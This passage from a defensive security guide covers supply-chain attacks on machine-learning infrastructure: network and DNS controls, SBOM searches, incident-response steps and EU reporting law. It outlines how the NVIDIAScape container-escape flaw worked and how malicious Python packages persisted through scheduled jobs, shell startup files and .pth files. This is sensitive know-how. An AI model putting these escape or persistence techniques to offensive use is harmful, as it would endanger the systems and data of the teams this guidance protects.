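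The firewall has to cover DNS as well, since the fake `torchtriton` package hid stolen data in DNS lookups. Machines should use a company DNS server that answers only for approved names. The team should also log refused connections, because a training job's attempt to contact an unknown address may be the first sign of an attack.

### Disposable machines and an internal mirror

Paulsen also recommends running each build in an environment that the team deletes after the job, which removes anything malware left behind to restart itself. Deletion doesn't undo the theft, and it destroys evidence, so build logs and network records should go to separate storage while the job is running. Permanent build machines, which teams often keep because GPU servers are expensive to recreate, need closer inspection after an attack.

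He also recommends installing packages from an internal mirror of approved versions. During an incident, the team can then block a bad version in one place and use the mirror's logs to see which machines downloaded it. A mirror that copies packages automatically, without approval, also keeps these logs.

### Why a container is weak isolation

A container with no secrets in its environment and no access to the user's home folder leaves little for ordinary credential stealers to find. Containers protect much less against code written to escape them, because they share the host's kernel and depend on privileged software outside them.

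GPU containers depend on one more such piece, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects them to the host's driver. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266:

1. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrator rights.
2. The helper inherited environment variables from the container image, so the image's author could choose some of its settings.
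3. One of those settings could make the helper load a library from inside the image.
4. The library then ran on the host with the helper's rights, outside the container.

The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* gives its severity score as 9.0 out of 10. Cloud services that run several customers' containers on the same GPU machine were most at risk, because one customer could have taken the others' data and models. Keeping the server off the internet would not have prevented the attack, because the malicious code is in the container image.

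The toolkit had a similar flaw in 2024 and another in 2026. The 2026 flaw affects versions up to 1.19.0 (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-24260*), so GPU servers should run at least 1.19.1. The team has to update the toolkit on the host, because rebuilding the images does not update it.

In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) advise against relying on containers alone. They recommend virtual machines or hardened container software such as gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it still has to break out of the virtual machine.

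Scanning an untrusted model file or converting it to Safetensors needs no GPU, so a team can do both in a virtual machine without the NVIDIA toolkit, a network connection or credentials. If a model needs its own Python code and a GPU, the team can test it on a separate rented cloud machine and delete the machine afterwards. The team should not test the model on the server that holds the company's other models.

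### Finding out who is affected

When news of a malicious release breaks, a team with an SBOM for every deployed image can search those lists instead of inspecting the machines one by one. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both have extensions for AI: CycloneDX has component types for models and data, and SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI software and datasets. This shortened CycloneDX example lists the malicious LiteLLM release and a model:

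```json
"components": [
  {
    "type": "library",
    "name": "litellm",
    "version": "1.107.0",
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0"
  },
  {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "Qwen2.5-0.5B",
    "version": "<commit identifier>",
    "hashes": [
      { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<hash of the weights file>" }
    ]
  }
]
```

The `purl`, or package URL, is a standard identifier that combines the package index, name and version. If the team keeps all its SBOMs in one folder, it can search them with jq, a command-line tool for JSON files:

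```
jq -r 'select(any(.. | objects;
         .name == "litellm" and .version == "1.107.0"))
       | input_filename' sboms/*.json
```

The command prints the name of each file that lists the bad version. Searching for a hash instead would find a malicious model stored under another name.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents for an inventory of an AI system. For each model, the inventory should give the producer, version, hash and licence, and the model it was fine-tuned from, which would let a team find models derived from one that turns out to be malicious. For each dataset, it should give the origin, hash and sensitivity. If whoever compiles the inventory has no access to the model file, the hash should read "unknown", as will usually be the case for models used through a provider's API.

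These lists leave out a good deal:

- An SBOM describes one product at one moment. A notebook or laptop usually has none, and neither does a build job that installed the malware and then disappeared.
- A list made from the requirements before a build can differ from the contents of the finished image. The G7 group therefore asks authors to record the stage at which they made it.
- Libraries compiled into a wheel may be missing, as may copied source code and the host's GPU driver.
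- A model's entry may cover only its weights file, so a changed chat template would not show up.

There is also no standard way to tell whether a component list is complete. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* makes this criticism of the latest government guidance, and it applies equally to AI component lists. If a search of these lists finds nothing, the team should still check the mirror's logs, the build logs and the Git history of its lock files.

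It can also search the disks of running machines. pip and uv record each installed package in a folder named after the package and its version, such as `litellm-1.107.0.dist-info`. An ordinary file search finds these folders without starting Python.

### After installing a compromised release

A team that finds the bad version on a machine should treat everything that machine could reach as exposed, even if the malware may never have run. The steps are as follows:

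1. Disconnect the machine from the network, or pause it if it is a virtual machine, before anyone runs Python or pip on it.
2. Save a copy of the disk, the build logs, the records of outbound connections and the cloud login history.
3. Rebuild from a clean base image, with package versions from before the attack, and empty the package caches first.
4. From a clean machine, revoke every credential that the infected one could read, and create new ones.
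5. Cancel the access tokens that cloud services have already issued.
6. Inspect whatever the machine published or changed since the infection.

Steps 1 and 2 come before changing any credentials because some malware reacts when they stop working. The code in `pantheon-agents` appears to contain a threat to wipe the user's files if it detects an invalid GitHub token, so OSV urges caution during the clean-up. Pausing a virtual machine is safer than only disconnecting it from the network, since code still running might treat a failed check as an invalid token.

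The team can't wait until all its machines are rebuilt before revoking credentials, because attackers may use stolen credentials within hours. One clean machine is enough to begin step 4 while colleagues rebuild the others. It is also better to revoke all the old credentials before creating replacements, even if some services stop for a while, because this avoids Aqua's mistake with Trivy.

Step 5 is easy to forget, but it matters because replacing the stored passwords does not cancel identity tokens that malware has already obtained. Help Net Security reports that StepSecurity advises reviewing the machine's managed identity (the account the cloud platform assigns to it), that account's roles, and the rules that let outside build jobs request access. If the platform cannot cancel a token, removing the permissions behind it limits what its holder can do.

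The inspection in step 6 depends on which credentials were on the machine:

| Exposed credential | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| GitHub tokens and SSH keys | Unfamiliar keys, repositories, tags and changes to pipeline files |
| PyPI publishing rights | Releases that match no pipeline run |
| Container registry passwords | Tags that now point to a different digest |
| Hugging Face tokens | New commits to the team's models, compared with stored hashes |
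| Cloud keys and tokens | Unexpected logins, new accounts and changed roles |
| Keys for AI providers | Usage and charges since the infection |

Anything the machine produced is also suspect. After attackers compromised the JavaScript library axios, Microsoft (2026) advised users to rebuild container images, deployment bundles and packages from affected pipeline runs rather than assume they were safe. Trained weights are harder to replace because retraining does not reproduce them exactly. The malware in the 2026 package attacks mainly stole credentials and is not known to have altered weights, so discarding a long training run would usually be excessive. Returning to a checkpoint from before the infection loses much less work, provided the checkpoint's hash matches one stored elsewhere.

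### Why reinstalling the clean version is not enough

Replacing a malicious package version with a clean one can leave the malware running, as StepSecurity found for version 0.7.4 of the Python package `mrmustard`. On import, that version collected SSH keys and cloud credentials, then set itself to restart through a job scheduled every 15 minutes, a command in the shell's startup file and a `.pth` file. Installing a clean version would not remove all of these, and the scheduled job would run even if no one used Python again.

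Malware can also fetch new parts later. Attackers who compromised packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing message-based programs, had turned off the parts of their malware that steal credentials and spread to other packages, but could have turned them on later through code left on infected machines. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise* (2026) recommends deleting the affected versions, emptying the installers' caches, looking for the leftover program and replacing any credentials the malware could have reached.

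Removing all the malicious code does not protect data that has already left the machine, as TechRadar notes in its advice to users of `agent-framework`. Rebuilding the machine is often quicker than proving that it is clean, especially if the team has a tested image and a lock file.

### Legal duties and official guidance in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to manufacturers of hardware and software products on the EU market, sets the most specific legal duties for this kind of incident. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. TechTarget lists the introduction or execution of malicious code in a product among the severe incidents, so a company that shipped a malicious package in its application would probably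 have to report it. A research group that ran the same package only on its own machines would generally not be a manufacturer under this law.

A manufacturer that learns of such an incident at 9:00 on a Monday must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday, a full notification by 9:00 on Thursday, and a final report within a month. For an actively exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The manufacturer submits each report once, through an online platform, to a national incident response team. In most cases the report also reaches ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

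The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Sources disagree on when the duty starts for organisations that support open-source projects, which the law calls stewards. TechTarget says they had to report from September, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says their duty will apply later. ENISA runs the platform, so its account is more reliable.

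The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's timeline. Manufacturers will then have to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

If the stolen data includes personal information, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, adds a separate duty to notify the authorities, normally within 72 hours. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit the duty to breaches likely to cause a high risk. The proposed changes, which are not yet law, would also give each member state one national entry point for incident reports.

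Official guidance on SBOMs is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner agencies updated their general recommendations on 29 July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new version raises the number of basic data fields from seven to 17 and adds file hashes, which the 2021 version did not require. It also applies to AI software, but creates no new legal requirements. The G7 list for AI systems, also optional, is meant to supplement these fields. The G7 group warns that an SBOM does little unless a team connects it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

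In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published a supplement to its general software framework that covers secure AI development. The supplement recommends that developers check the origin and integrity of models they obtain from others and protect their own weights and training data from tampering. A customer can make these recommendations binding by including them in a contract.
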